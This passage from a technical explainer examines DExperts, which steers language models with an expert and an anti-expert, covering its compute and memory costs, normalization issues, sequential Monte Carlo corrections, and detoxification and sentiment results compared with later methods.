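Truncation also limits steering, because the expert can't bring back a token that truncation has removed. If the base model gives a single token a probability of 0.9 or more, the nucleus contains only that token, and DExperts picks it at any control strength, even if the anti-expert gives it a high probability too. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so they could adjust and sample from only those.

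### Time and memory

Liu and colleagues timed each method on a single graphics processor (GPU), with GPT-2 Large as the base model. The table gives the average time per continuation of up to 20 tokens. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| | Seconds | Relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.240 | 2.6 |
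| DExperts, anti-expert only (large) | 0.248 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

Liu and colleagues say that generation takes two to three times as long as with the base model, which slightly underestimates the time for the large version. Three models of the same size should take 0.282 seconds, but the large version took 0.052 seconds longer. The anti-expert-only form, with two large models, took 0.060 seconds longer than expected. Truncating, subtracting and sampling therefore seem to add about 3 milliseconds per token, regardless of the number of models.

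PPLM is so much slower because it computes gradients through the base model repeatedly for each token, 10 times in this experiment, while DExperts only runs its models forward. The three predictions within a DExperts step don't depend on each other, so three GPUs could compute them at the same time, and a step would take about as long as the slowest model. The steps must still happen in order because each prediction depends on the tokens already chosen.

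All three models also have to fit in memory. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. An expert and anti-expert of the same size triple that to 4.6 gigabytes, while two small models of 124 million parameters add only about a third. The proportion shrinks with a bigger base model. In the Llama 2 example in the previous section, the two 7-billion-parameter models together add 20 percent to the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model.

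Each model also needs memory for the text. In every layer, a language model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and uses them when it processes later tokens. These vectors don't change as the text grows, so programs usually store them and process only the newest token at each step. This is called key-value caching. Without it, all three models would have to process the whole text again at every step.

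DExperts needs three such caches because each model computes the vectors with its own weights. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers, so the cache stores $2\times36\times1280=92{,}160$ numbers per token, or 184 kilobytes at two bytes each. The total is small for a 12-token prompt and a 20-token continuation. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's limit, the cache takes 189 megabytes per model, or 566 megabytes for three models of this size. A server that generates many texts at once needs that much memory for each text.

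### Normalizing each token is not normalizing the text

A product of experts over whole texts would use the same exponents as DExperts but normalize once over all possible texts instead of at every token, which can produce very different results.

In an invented example, $\alpha=1$ and there is no truncation. The first token is A or B, and all three models give each a probability of 0.5. The text then has either a toxic or a harmless continuation. The base model gives the toxic continuation a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. After either token, the expert gives it 0.2 and the anti-expert gives it 0.8. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is therefore 0.25 for the toxic continuation and 4 for the harmless one.

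At the first token the ratio is 1, so per-token decoding picks A half the time. After A, the weights are $0.9\times0.25=0.225$ for the toxic continuation and $0.1\times4=0.4$ for the harmless one, so 36 percent of these texts turn out toxic. After B, the weights are 0.025 and 3.6, and less than 1 percent do. The whole-text product uses the same weights but compares all four texts with each other at once:

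| | Base model | Per-token decoding | Whole-text product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then toxic | 0.45 | 0.180 | 0.053 |
| A, then harmless | 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.094 |
| B, then toxic | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| B, then harmless | 0.45 | 0.497 | 0.847 |
| All toxic texts | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Per-token decoding produces three times as many toxic texts as the whole-text product. It picks A too often because nothing at the first step shows that A leads to toxic text. At the second step, the weights add up to only 0.625 after A, compared with 3.625 after B, but dividing by the normalizer removes this difference by rescaling both sets to sum to one. The whole-text product keeps the difference, so only 15 percent of its texts begin with A.

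Truncation widens the gap between per-token decoding and the whole-text product. With the nucleus at 0.9, only the toxic continuation remains after A and only the harmless one after B. Per-token decoding therefore produces toxic texts half the time, as often as the unsteered base model. The whole-text product of the truncated model produces them only 6 percent of the time, because it gives A a low probability. The example is extreme, since a toxic continuation in real text unfolds over several tokens, and steering can redirect the text at each one.

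The general relation between the two distributions is simple. Per-token decoding divides by $Z_t$ at every step, and the whole-text product doesn't, so for a text $x$

$$P_{\text{whole}}(x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{token}}(x)\prod_t Z_t.$$

A small $Z_t$ means that, at step $t$, the base model puts most of its probability on tokens that the anti-expert rates as more likely than the expert does. The whole-text product penalizes texts that reach such a point.

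Chan and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 using the product of two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each under both kinds of product. Per-token normalization gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". A word like "a" is likely to come first under both prompts, so the per-token product favors it before it is clear how the sentence will end.

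As a check, they scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with this prompt's probabilities at 0.958, while the per-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference is large, although the experiment covers only one pair of prompts and has no anti-expert.

### Correcting the mismatch with sequential Monte Carlo

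Computing the whole-text product exactly would require listing all possible texts, which is impossible. A program can instead use the relation above to approximate it, by generating several texts with per-token decoding and weighting each by the product of its normalizers, which it has already computed. This is importance sampling, the same correction Merchant and Levy used to justify their method.

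The drawback is that the program finishes every text before finding out that most of them have negligible weights. Sequential Monte Carlo compares the texts while they are still incomplete. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called particles, and repeats three operations:

- It extends each particle by one token, using per-token decoding.
- It multiplies each particle's weight by the normalizer $Z_t$ of that step.
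- It resamples, which means drawing a new set of particles from the current one with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising texts are copied, poor ones tend to disappear, and all weights become equal again.

In the invented example, about five of ten particles would start with A and five with B. At the second step, each A particle gets a weight of 0.625 and each B particle a weight of 3.625, so the A particles have 15 percent of the total weight. After resampling, one or two of the ten texts start with A on average, and the expected share of toxic texts is 6 percent.

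Resampling at every step would needlessly reduce the variety of the particles, so programs usually wait until the weights are uneven. They measure unevenness by the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals the number of particles if all weights are the same. Here it is 6.7 out of 10. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90 percent of the number of particles, so they would resample here. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives one third as an example threshold, and with that threshold the program would keep the unequal weights for the next step.

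Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show the problem with filtering one token at a time. They asked for continuations of "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. A token-by-token filter allowed "infl", which is short enough but is the start of "inflation". Sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several candidate texts (particles) at once, found a fluent continuation made of short words. They also tried a product of two prompts, and the particles were better when both prompts influenced the choice of each new token than when one prompt was used to propose the token and the other to score it afterwards.

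Chan and colleagues prove that, given the text so far, drawing the next token from the per-token product minimizes the variance of the next weight update. Ordinary DExperts decoding is therefore a natural way to propose tokens even when the goal is to sample from the whole-text product.

#### What the correction costs

Lew and colleagues say their method takes about as much computation as beam search, which also extends several texts in parallel. Particles often begin with the same words, so their program stores the key and value vectors of each shared beginning only once. Chan and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B on a task that required correctly structured data files. The model alone took 0.33 seconds per file. Multiplying the token probabilities from two prompts at each step took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. When they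 combined models with different tokenizers byte by byte, 10 particles took between 76 and 155 seconds.

DExperts with 10 particles would need up to 30 model predictions per position instead of three. Judging by the 2021 timings for large experts, running the particles one after another would take about 3.3 seconds per continuation, an eighth of PPLM's time. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need memory for more caches. The 10 resulting texts are also not independent, since many share the same earlier text. Toxicity measures in this field use 25 separate continuations per prompt, so a fair comparison would need 25 runs.

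The method matches the whole-text product exactly only with infinitely many particles. Chan and colleagues cite a proof, as do Loula and colleagues, that the number of particles needed for a good importance-sampling approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one the texts are sampled from. On their own tasks, however, Chan and colleagues found that the approximation improved little beyond 10 to 25 particles.

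The benefits so far are uneven. Loula and colleagues had language models write database queries under a grammar that blocks invalid tokens. Weighting the finished texts by their normalizers raised accuracy from 55.9 to 59.7 percent. The same correction made no significant difference when the models had to state a planning goal in a formal language. Chan and colleagues tested Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on sorting words alphabetically with two combined prompts. The product's accuracy was 26.2 percent with per-token normalization and 28.5 percent with sequential Monte Carlo, and the confidence intervals slightly overlap.

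#### The missing test with anti-experts

None of these three groups tested the correction on a model with an anti-expert. Lew and colleagues worked with strict rules and products of prompts, Loula and colleagues with grammars and programs that check the output, and Chan and colleagues with positive combinations of models and prompts. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that their standard weights for partial texts can fail for contrastive combinations, such as the squared difference of two probabilities, which can be zero for a partial text and positive for its continuation. The DExperts ratio doesn't have this problem because the softmax never gives a probability of zero.

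With an anti-expert, the normalizer can exceed one, as it did in the "he grabbed" example, whereas a grammar that only blocks tokens keeps it at one or below. If $Z_t$ were 1.2 at every step, texts that run 20 tokens longer would gain a factor of 38 in weight, whatever their content. If the steered model also ended its text with a probability of one sixth or less after each token, the weights of all texts would add up to infinity, and there would be no whole-text product to sample from.

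Loula and colleagues warn that the normalizing sum has to converge, and note that it will if the factor multiplying the base model has an upper bound. The ratio in DExperts has no upper bound that holds for texts of every length. A fixed length limit, such as the 20 tokens in the detoxification experiments, makes the sum finite, but the preference for longer texts could remain when lengths vary.

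Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the product more faithfully, including the errors from applying the standard of online comments to all text. The invented example assumes that the ratio identifies toxic continuations correctly. How much toxicity the correction would remove from real text is an open question.

#### Looking ahead instead

Another remedy is to estimate what is likely to follow each candidate token before choosing one. In the invented example, a program that had the later normalizers could give A and B the weights 0.625 and 3.625 at the first step. It would then pick A 15 percent of the time and match the whole-text product without any particles. Loula and colleagues point out that per-token decoding becomes exact if it uses the expected value of the future factors. Computing that value exactly is infeasible for real text, because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its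 vocabulary and therefore about $10^{89}$ possible continuations of 19 tokens.

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the base model with a much simpler hidden Markov model for this calculation only. A hidden Markov model assumes that a text moves through a sequence of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next word. Because the rest of the text depends only on the current state in this model, a program can sum over all possible continuations in a number of steps proportional to their length.

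Hidden Markov models retain earlier context poorly. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave one the words "they fired the coach after just one", replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed its predictions, although "season" is a much more likely next word for a coach. They therefore use the base model's internal representation of the text to estimate the current state, and use the hidden Markov model only to predict what follows. The same hidden Markov model works for all prompts, so the program can calculate most of the look-ahead values in advance.

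This adds only 14 percent to the generation time, much less than the extra models in DExperts add, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that it also reduces toxicity. However, the method works only for properties that the hidden Markov model can evaluate efficiently, such as a rule about which words appear or the output of a simple classifier. The DExperts ratio comes from two neural language models whose predictions depend on the entire text, so the method can't calculate the ratio's future values in the same way.

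## Results on detoxification

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 Large produces toxic text from nontoxic prompts, and how much of it DExperts prevents. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and set the control strength of DExperts to $\alpha=2$. Every method in the table used nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts.

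| | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Nontoxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

Without steering, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52 percent of the prompts. DExperts lowered this to 12.8 percent. If each model's continuations all had the same independent chance of being toxic, about 1 in 35 would be toxic for GPT-2 and 1 in 180 for DExperts.

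But DExperts also raised perplexity by 27 percent, slightly more than DAPT did. The continuations remained almost as varied as before, with Dist-1 unchanged at 0.58 and Dist-2 and Dist-3 each falling from 0.85 to 0.84. DExperts therefore doesn't lower toxicity by repeating a few safe phrases.

PPLM had almost no effect here, although Gehman and colleagues had reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 for it and 0.48 for plain GPT-2. Much of the discrepancy may be because they generated only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM. With so few, the toxicity probability for plain GPT-2 could also be as low as 0.23. But Liu and colleagues chose PPLM's settings by testing them on only 20 prompts, so better settings may exist.

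The DExperts paper ran GeDi with its developers' recommended settings, including a penalty on repeated words. Such a penalty pushes a model toward less expected words, so it probably accounts for part of GeDi's perplexity of 60.

### Why the expert alone does so little

Sampling directly from the nontoxic expert lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.520 to 0.464, even though the expert was fine-tuned only on comments that no annotator had labeled toxic. Fine-tuning on these comments raises the probability of the words in them but lowers the probability of insults only as a side effect, and the model can still produce insults it learned in its original training.

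In a hypothetical example, an insult has a probability of 2 percent under the base model, 1 percent under the expert and 10 percent under the anti-expert. Sampling from the expert alone halves the chance of the insult. DExperts at $\alpha=2$ multiplies the insult's weight by $(0.01/0.10)^2$, or one hundredth, reducing its probability to roughly 0.02 percent. Other uncommon words could also have a probability of 1 percent under the expert, so only the comparison with the anti-expert's 10 percent distinguishes the insult from them.

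The expert's perplexity is 40.61 for a related reason. It learned to write in the style of online comments, which is unusual in a news article or blog post. The anti-expert learned the same style, so much of it cancels in DExperts. Liu and colleagues use the expert for its contrast with the anti-expert. They don't claim that the expert is free of social bias, and they consider a bias-free language model impossible.

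DAPT also learns only from wanted text, yet it did better than the expert alone. Its training documents came from the same kind of web pages as the prompts, and Perspective both selected those documents and scored the results. Even with these advantages, DAPT produced a toxic continuation for 36 percent of the prompts. Subtracting the anti-expert from the base model, without a tuned expert, reduced the figure to 19 percent, so most of the effect seems to come from the anti-expert.

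### What human readers noticed

For their human evaluation, Liu and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare DExperts with each of GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. They picked 120 prompts at random and, for each pairing, drew two continuations per prompt from each method, which gave 960 pairs of texts. Three workers judged which text in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt, and could rate the two equal.

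The workers judged DExperts less toxic more often than they did each of the four alternatives. In the comparison with GPT-2, they chose DExperts as less toxic 10 percent more often than they chose GPT-2, and they rated the two as equally fluent even though DExperts had higher perplexity.

The 10 percent difference is much smaller than the reduction of three quarters, but the automatic measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw continuations drawn at random. At a rate of 1 in 35, only about 7 of the 240 pairs with GPT-2 would include a GPT-2 text that Perspective counts as toxic. In most pairs, the workers were probably comparing two harmless or mildly unpleasant texts. Their judgments support the direction of the effect, but the pairs included too few seriously toxic texts to check its size.

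### Control strength and fluency

Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha=2$ after plotting toxicity against perplexity on 1,000 nontoxic prompts for values of $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2. Toxicity fell smoothly as perplexity rose. Users can therefore adjust the balance between toxicity and fluency by changing $\alpha$, without retraining, whereas DAPT's balance is fixed once training ends.

One of their example prompts is about a woman who kisses a man and poses with him in a photo booth, and it ends with "and watched him". GPT-2 continues with a scene of sex in a bathroom. DExperts continues with "go about his daily chores like a good girlfriend should" at $\alpha=1$, and with the man playing drums on a rooftop with his band at $\alpha=2$. The continuation at $\alpha=1$ is demeaning but contains no offensive word, so a toxicity classifier can easily miss it.

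A method can look less toxic just because its user accepted a higher perplexity, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar perplexity. DAPT and DExperts have similar perplexities, at 31.21 and 32.41, and DExperts has about a third of DAPT's toxicity probability. GeDi can't be compared this way. Its exponent $\omega$ also sets the strength of control, but Liu and colleagues left it at the recommended value of 30, so their results don't show how GeDi's toxicity changes with perplexity.

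### Longer texts and provocative prompts

The experiment's twenty-token outputs are about one sentence long, so they can't show whether DExperts remains effective over a page of text, where every steered token becomes part of the input to all three models. Small distortions could build up, or an argument could become hostile only in its third paragraph.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested their own look-ahead method on continuations of 1,000 tokens. It lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.226 to 0.006 with almost no change in perplexity. They did not run DExperts at this length. Plain GPT-2 scored slightly lower on these long texts than on short ones, where it scored 0.254, although a longer text has more room for an insult. A single score for a long text may dilute one abusive sentence, so a fair test would also need to score the text in parts.

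The choice of nontoxic prompts matters even more, because it limits the result to users who receive abuse without asking for it. The result doesn't cover a user who starts with an insult or asks for a summary of a hateful document. In those cases the base model may put nearly all its probability on toxic tokens, and candidate truncation prevents DExperts from choosing a token outside the base model's top candidates.

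### Scores that change with the classifier

These figures are hard to compare with later ones because Perspective has changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. The number of toxic prompts fell 46 percent, from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

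Some of the change was clearly an improvement. The toxicity score of a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and that of "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. In the other direction, 232 prompts that had counted as nontoxic now counted as toxic. The largest increases were for prompts with slurs or swearwords, often joined to other words, which the old version had missed.

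These 232 prompts are only 0.3 percent of the nontoxic ones, so the DExperts prompts would be nearly the same today. The scores of the continuations are a bigger problem. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored published continuations from six sources, including DExperts, plain GPT-2 and UDDIA, a 2022 detoxification method whose developers had copied their comparison figures from Liu and colleagues. UDDIA's maximum toxicity score fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of its publication, although the text was the same.

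DExperts was slightly ahead of UDDIA in the old scores, and it seems to have stayed ahead when Pozzobon and colleagues scored every method with the same version of the toxicity scorer. Comparing UDDIA's new score with the old DExperts score of 0.314 would instead make UDDIA look much better. Pozzobon and colleagues rescaled the results so that the least toxic method got 0 and the most toxic got 1. DExperts, which had the lowest old score, barely moved on this scale, while UDDIA moved toward the toxic end and DAPT moved away from it.

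Rescoring also changed results outside detoxification research. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models by the share of their outputs that Perspective classified as toxic. HELM had been running for less than six months when rescoring moved OpenAI's text-curie-001 from 35th to 23rd place.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend always rescoring old texts instead of copying old scores. This will be impossible with Perspective once the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February, and it does not directly help users move to a replacement. The published continuations will still be available, so researchers can repeat the DExperts comparison with another classifier if they rescore every method.

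### Reinforcement learning and look-ahead methods

A results table from Yidou-Weng and colleagues shows how mixed scores can mislead. It covers GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts and includes these rows:

| | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
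| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 |

The table's figures for PPLM, DAPT and DExperts are identical to those from 2021, when plain GPT-2 scored 0.527, but its score for GPT-2 is now 0.385. Compared with this lower score, PPLM and DAPT appear to make GPT-2 more toxic, and DExperts appears to reduce maximum toxicity by less than a fifth. GPT-2's score fell by 27 percent, about the same as UDDIA's drop of 29 percent, so the new version of Perspective could explain the change, although other differences in the set-up may contribute. If the DExperts score had fallen by the same proportion, it would now be about 0.23, but only rescoring could confirm this guess.

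It is safer to compare each method with the GPT-2 score from its own experiment. DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by 75 percent, from 0.520 to 0.128. LTLA, the look-ahead method of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, reduced it by 94 percent, from 0.254 to 0.015, with a perplexity increase of 17 percent instead of 27. TRACE, an earlier method from the same group with an ordinary hidden Markov model, did almost as well. (In their introduction, Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe the drop from 0.254 to 0.015 as a fall in average toxicity, but the numbers are toxicity probabilities.)

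Comparing percentages doesn't remove every difference between the experiments. LTLA steers with a simple classifier trained on Perspective's scores, and the evaluation also uses Perspective, whereas DExperts learned from human labels. Part of LTLA's lead may therefore come from learning to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic, including text it scores wrongly.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues group three training methods, PPO, Quark and DPO, as reinforcement learning. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and Quark train the model on its own outputs with a reward for low toxicity, while DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it on pairs of better and worse texts. All three change the base model's weights, so generation afterwards needs no additional models.

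It is unclear which GPT-2 score is the right baseline for these three methods, but they reduce the toxicity probability by more than DExperts' 75 percent with either one. The reduction is 83 to 90 percent from a baseline of 0.254, and 92 to 95 percent from 0.520. For someone who can retrain the base model, reinforcement learning therefore removes more toxicity, at least as Perspective measures it. DExperts remains useful if retraining is impossible, or if users want to adjust the strength of control themselves.

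The perplexities of PPO and Quark are about half that of plain GPT-2. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suspect that such low values come from models that have collapsed into a narrow range of safe text. This explanation fits DPO, whose Dist-3 is 0.78, compared with 0.86 for GPT-2. It fits PPO and Quark less well, since their Dist-3 is 0.84, the same as for DExperts. Their perplexities may instead be low because they come from a different measurement.

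### A rerun from 2026

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, avoided the problem of old scores by rerunning DExperts and other methods and scoring all the new outputs. They used GPT-2 Large and 1,199 "challenging" prompts, a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that tends to provoke toxic text. For each prompt, they sampled three 20-token continuations at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always outputs its most likely token.

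| | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |

Here both toxicity measures use three continuations instead of 25. DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by 12 percent, while GeDi, which DExperts had outperformed in 2021, reduced it by 61 percent. Toxification Reversal and DeStein change the model's internal activations. RAD (reward-augmented decoding) raises the probability of tokens that a separate reward model scores highly. The table gives RAD's result for a control setting of 50. Stronger settings lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity.

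DExperts barely changed the perplexity either, which suggests that it barely changed the text. A likely reason is the temperature of 0.1, which makes a token about 22,000 times as likely as one whose logit is lower by 1. If a program applies this temperature to the base model before truncating, the nucleus usually contains only one token, and the expert and anti-expert then cannot change which token is chosen.

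SASA, which also adjusts the probabilities of candidate tokens, supports this explanation. It lowered maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.580 at a temperature of 0.1, but from 0.912 to 0.501 at a temperature of 1.0 with 25 continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias did not include DExperts in the second test, so it is unknown whether DExperts would also do better at the higher temperature. Low temperature can't fully explain the result, because GeDi and RAD also adjust token probabilities and worked well at 0.1. The default control strength for DExperts may have been too low for provocative prompts.

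On two milder sets of prompts, DExperts reduced toxicity by a small amount in absolute terms but by more in proportion. It lowered the toxicity probability from 7.2 to 5.7 percent on AttaQ, a collection of adversarial questions, and from 1.4 to 0.8 percent on BOLD, which tests for social bias. GeDi did slightly better on both.

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, leaves the next-token probabilities alone and changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Let $X$ be these embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the resulting continuation. TIDE adds small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings, scaled by $\mu$, and checks how the score responds:

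$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i.$$

TIDE computes $g$ by averaging the random changes to the embeddings, with a positive sign for those that raise toxicity and a negative sign for those that lower it. This average estimates the direction in which toxicity rises, so TIDE moves the embeddings the opposite way. With GPT-2, it tries $N=8$ random changes per step and needs about three steps per prompt. This takes 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for RAD.

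TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 needs a caveat. During steering, the text is scored by Perspective at every step, and the method stops when the score drops below 0.5. The evaluation also uses Perspective, counting the continuations that score above 0.5. As a check, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. TIDE's maximum toxicity was then 0.114 and RAD's was 0.121, a difference of 6 percent, compared with 25 percent under Perspective. Most of TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 therefore came from using the same classifier for steering and testing.

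Newer models also produce toxic text when the prompts are provocative. On the challenging prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.617 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.588 for Gemma 2 2B, close to GPT-2's 0.639. It was lower for Qwen3 4B, at 0.295. Saglam and Kalogerias did not run DExperts on these models because its existing implementation was built for GPT-2. Using DExperts with a new model would first require tuning an expert and anti-expert that share that model's tokenizer.

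They also tested these models before any safety training, so the results don't apply to chat assistants. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-VL-2B, by having it caption images from a collection of hateful memes. They compared LTLA with a prompt that asks for inoffensive captions and with no control, but not with DExperts. Neither set of experiments therefore shows how much a tuned expert and anti-expert would add to a model already trained to avoid abuse.

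## Results on sentiment control and on rewriting existing text

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues steered the sentiment of GPT-2 Large. They tuned the expert on positive movie reviews and the anti-expert on negative ones. The reviews come from SST-5, where people rated each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Liu and colleagues set the control strength $\alpha$ to $3.2$ for positive text and $-3.2$ for negative text.

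The prompts came from web pages on all subjects, so the experiment also tests whether models tuned on film reviews can steer other kinds of text. Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings of 4 to 10 tokens, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and labeled every continuation as positive or negative with a classifier from the software company Hugging Face. They then formed three sets:

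- 5,000 neutral prompts, for which 12 or 13 of the 25 continuations were positive
- 2,500 negative prompts, for which none were positive
- 2,500 positive prompts, for which 24 or 25 were positive

The table shows the percentage of positive continuations under each method, so higher numbers are better in the first two columns and lower numbers are better in the last two.

| | Toward positive: neutral prompts | Toward positive: negative prompts | Toward negative: neutral prompts | Toward negative: positive prompts |
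|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 50.02 | 0.00 | 50.02 | 99.08 |
| PPLM | 52.68 | 8.72 | 39.05 | 89.74 |
| CTRL | 61.81 | 18.88 | 37.63 | 79.05 |
| DAPT | 77.24 | 14.17 | 33.28 | 87.43 |
| GeDi | 86.01 | 26.80 | 8.73 | 39.57 |
| Model tuned on the wanted sentiment, alone | 79.83 | 43.80 | 24.32 | 61.67 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72 | 4.43 | 34.05 | 93.75 |
| DExperts, large | 94.46 | 36.42 | 3.77 | 35.99 |

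On neutral prompts, DExperts produced the intended sentiment about 95 percent of the time, for both positive and negative targets. Its perplexity was about 46, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2. GeDi had the next best control, but its perplexity was higher, at 58 for positive text and 84 for negative text.

The classifier was trained on SST-5, as DExperts was, which could favor DExperts over GeDi, whose models were trained on a different set of film reviews. When Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on SST-5, its results worsened by one or two percentage points, so the shared training data doesn't explain DExperts' lead.

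### The expert alone and the anti-expert alone

The positive expert alone produced positive continuations of negative prompts 43.80 percent of the time, compared with 36.42 percent for full DExperts. It did so by changing the subject. Liu and colleagues found that the sentiment experts tend to steer every text toward movies, so a prompt about a failing company could get a positive continuation that praises a film. The positive expert's perplexity was 64.32.

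DExperts can't change the subject as easily, because it can choose only tokens to which the base model assigns high probability. This keeps the text relevant but limits how far it can steer continuations of prompts that GPT-2 always continues negatively. The expert's advantage also appeared only when steering from negative to positive. On positive prompts, the model tuned on negative reviews left 61.67 percent of the continuations positive, compared with 35.99 percent for DExperts.

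Subtracting the negative anti-expert without adding a positive expert barely worked on negative prompts, where only 4.43 percent of the continuations were positive. Even this may overstate the effect, because plain GPT-2, which scored exactly zero, would probably score somewhat higher on a fresh sample. The zero suggests that Liu and colleagues scored the same continuations they had used to select the prompts. A prompt with a 4 percent chance of a positive continuation would still produce none in 25 attempts about a third of the time.

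The anti-expert-only form removed most of the toxicity in detoxification, but Liu and colleagues conclude that moving away from negative sentiment doesn't give enough guidance toward positive sentiment. Removing abuse is enough to make text nontoxic, whereas a sentence without complaints may still be a flat report of bad news. The anti-expert-only form also amplifies the base model's tendencies, which on these prompts are toward negative text. The comparison slightly disadvantages this form, because Liu and colleagues ran it at a control strength of 2.0 instead of 3.2.

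### Why negative steering is easier

DExperts steered 64 percent of the continuations of positive prompts to a negative tone, but only 36 percent of the continuations of negative prompts to a positive one. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make positive text negative than the reverse. For example, adding "but" and a complaint can turn a cheerful sentence negative, while few plausible continuations would make a sentence about a fatal accident positive.

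Prompt selection may account for a small part of the gap. All 25 continuations had to be negative for a prompt to count as negative, but 24 positive ones were enough for a prompt to count as positive, so the negative set is slightly more extreme.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the same asymmetry when they compared DExperts with GPT-2 and four other methods on 1,200 pairs of continuations, with three workers judging each pair. When the task was to steer positive prompts toward negative sentiment, they judged DExperts better at this than GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62 to 78 percent of comparisons. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its texts were much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

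For turning negative prompts positive, the workers preferred DExperts to every alternative on sentiment, fluency and relevance. They found its output more fluent than plain GPT-2's, although its perplexity was higher. Perplexity therefore overstates the loss of fluency that readers notice, at least in texts of 20 tokens.

### Reversing the sign and raising the control strength

The same two tuned models can steer text toward positive or negative sentiment, because a negative $\alpha$ swaps their roles. If a word is twice as likely under the positive model as under the negative one, $\alpha=3.2$ multiplies its weight by $2^{3.2}$, or about 9, and $\alpha=-3.2$ divides it by the same factor.

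For example, Liu and colleagues steered continuations of the neutral prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from" toward positive and negative sentiment. At $\alpha=3.2$, the continuation is about accepting how important automation is to business success. At $\alpha=-3.2$, it begins with "bad thinking", followed by a prediction that automation will fail because its logic is incoherent. Detoxification can be reversed in the same way, and Liu and colleagues warn that people could use any such method to generate hateful text.

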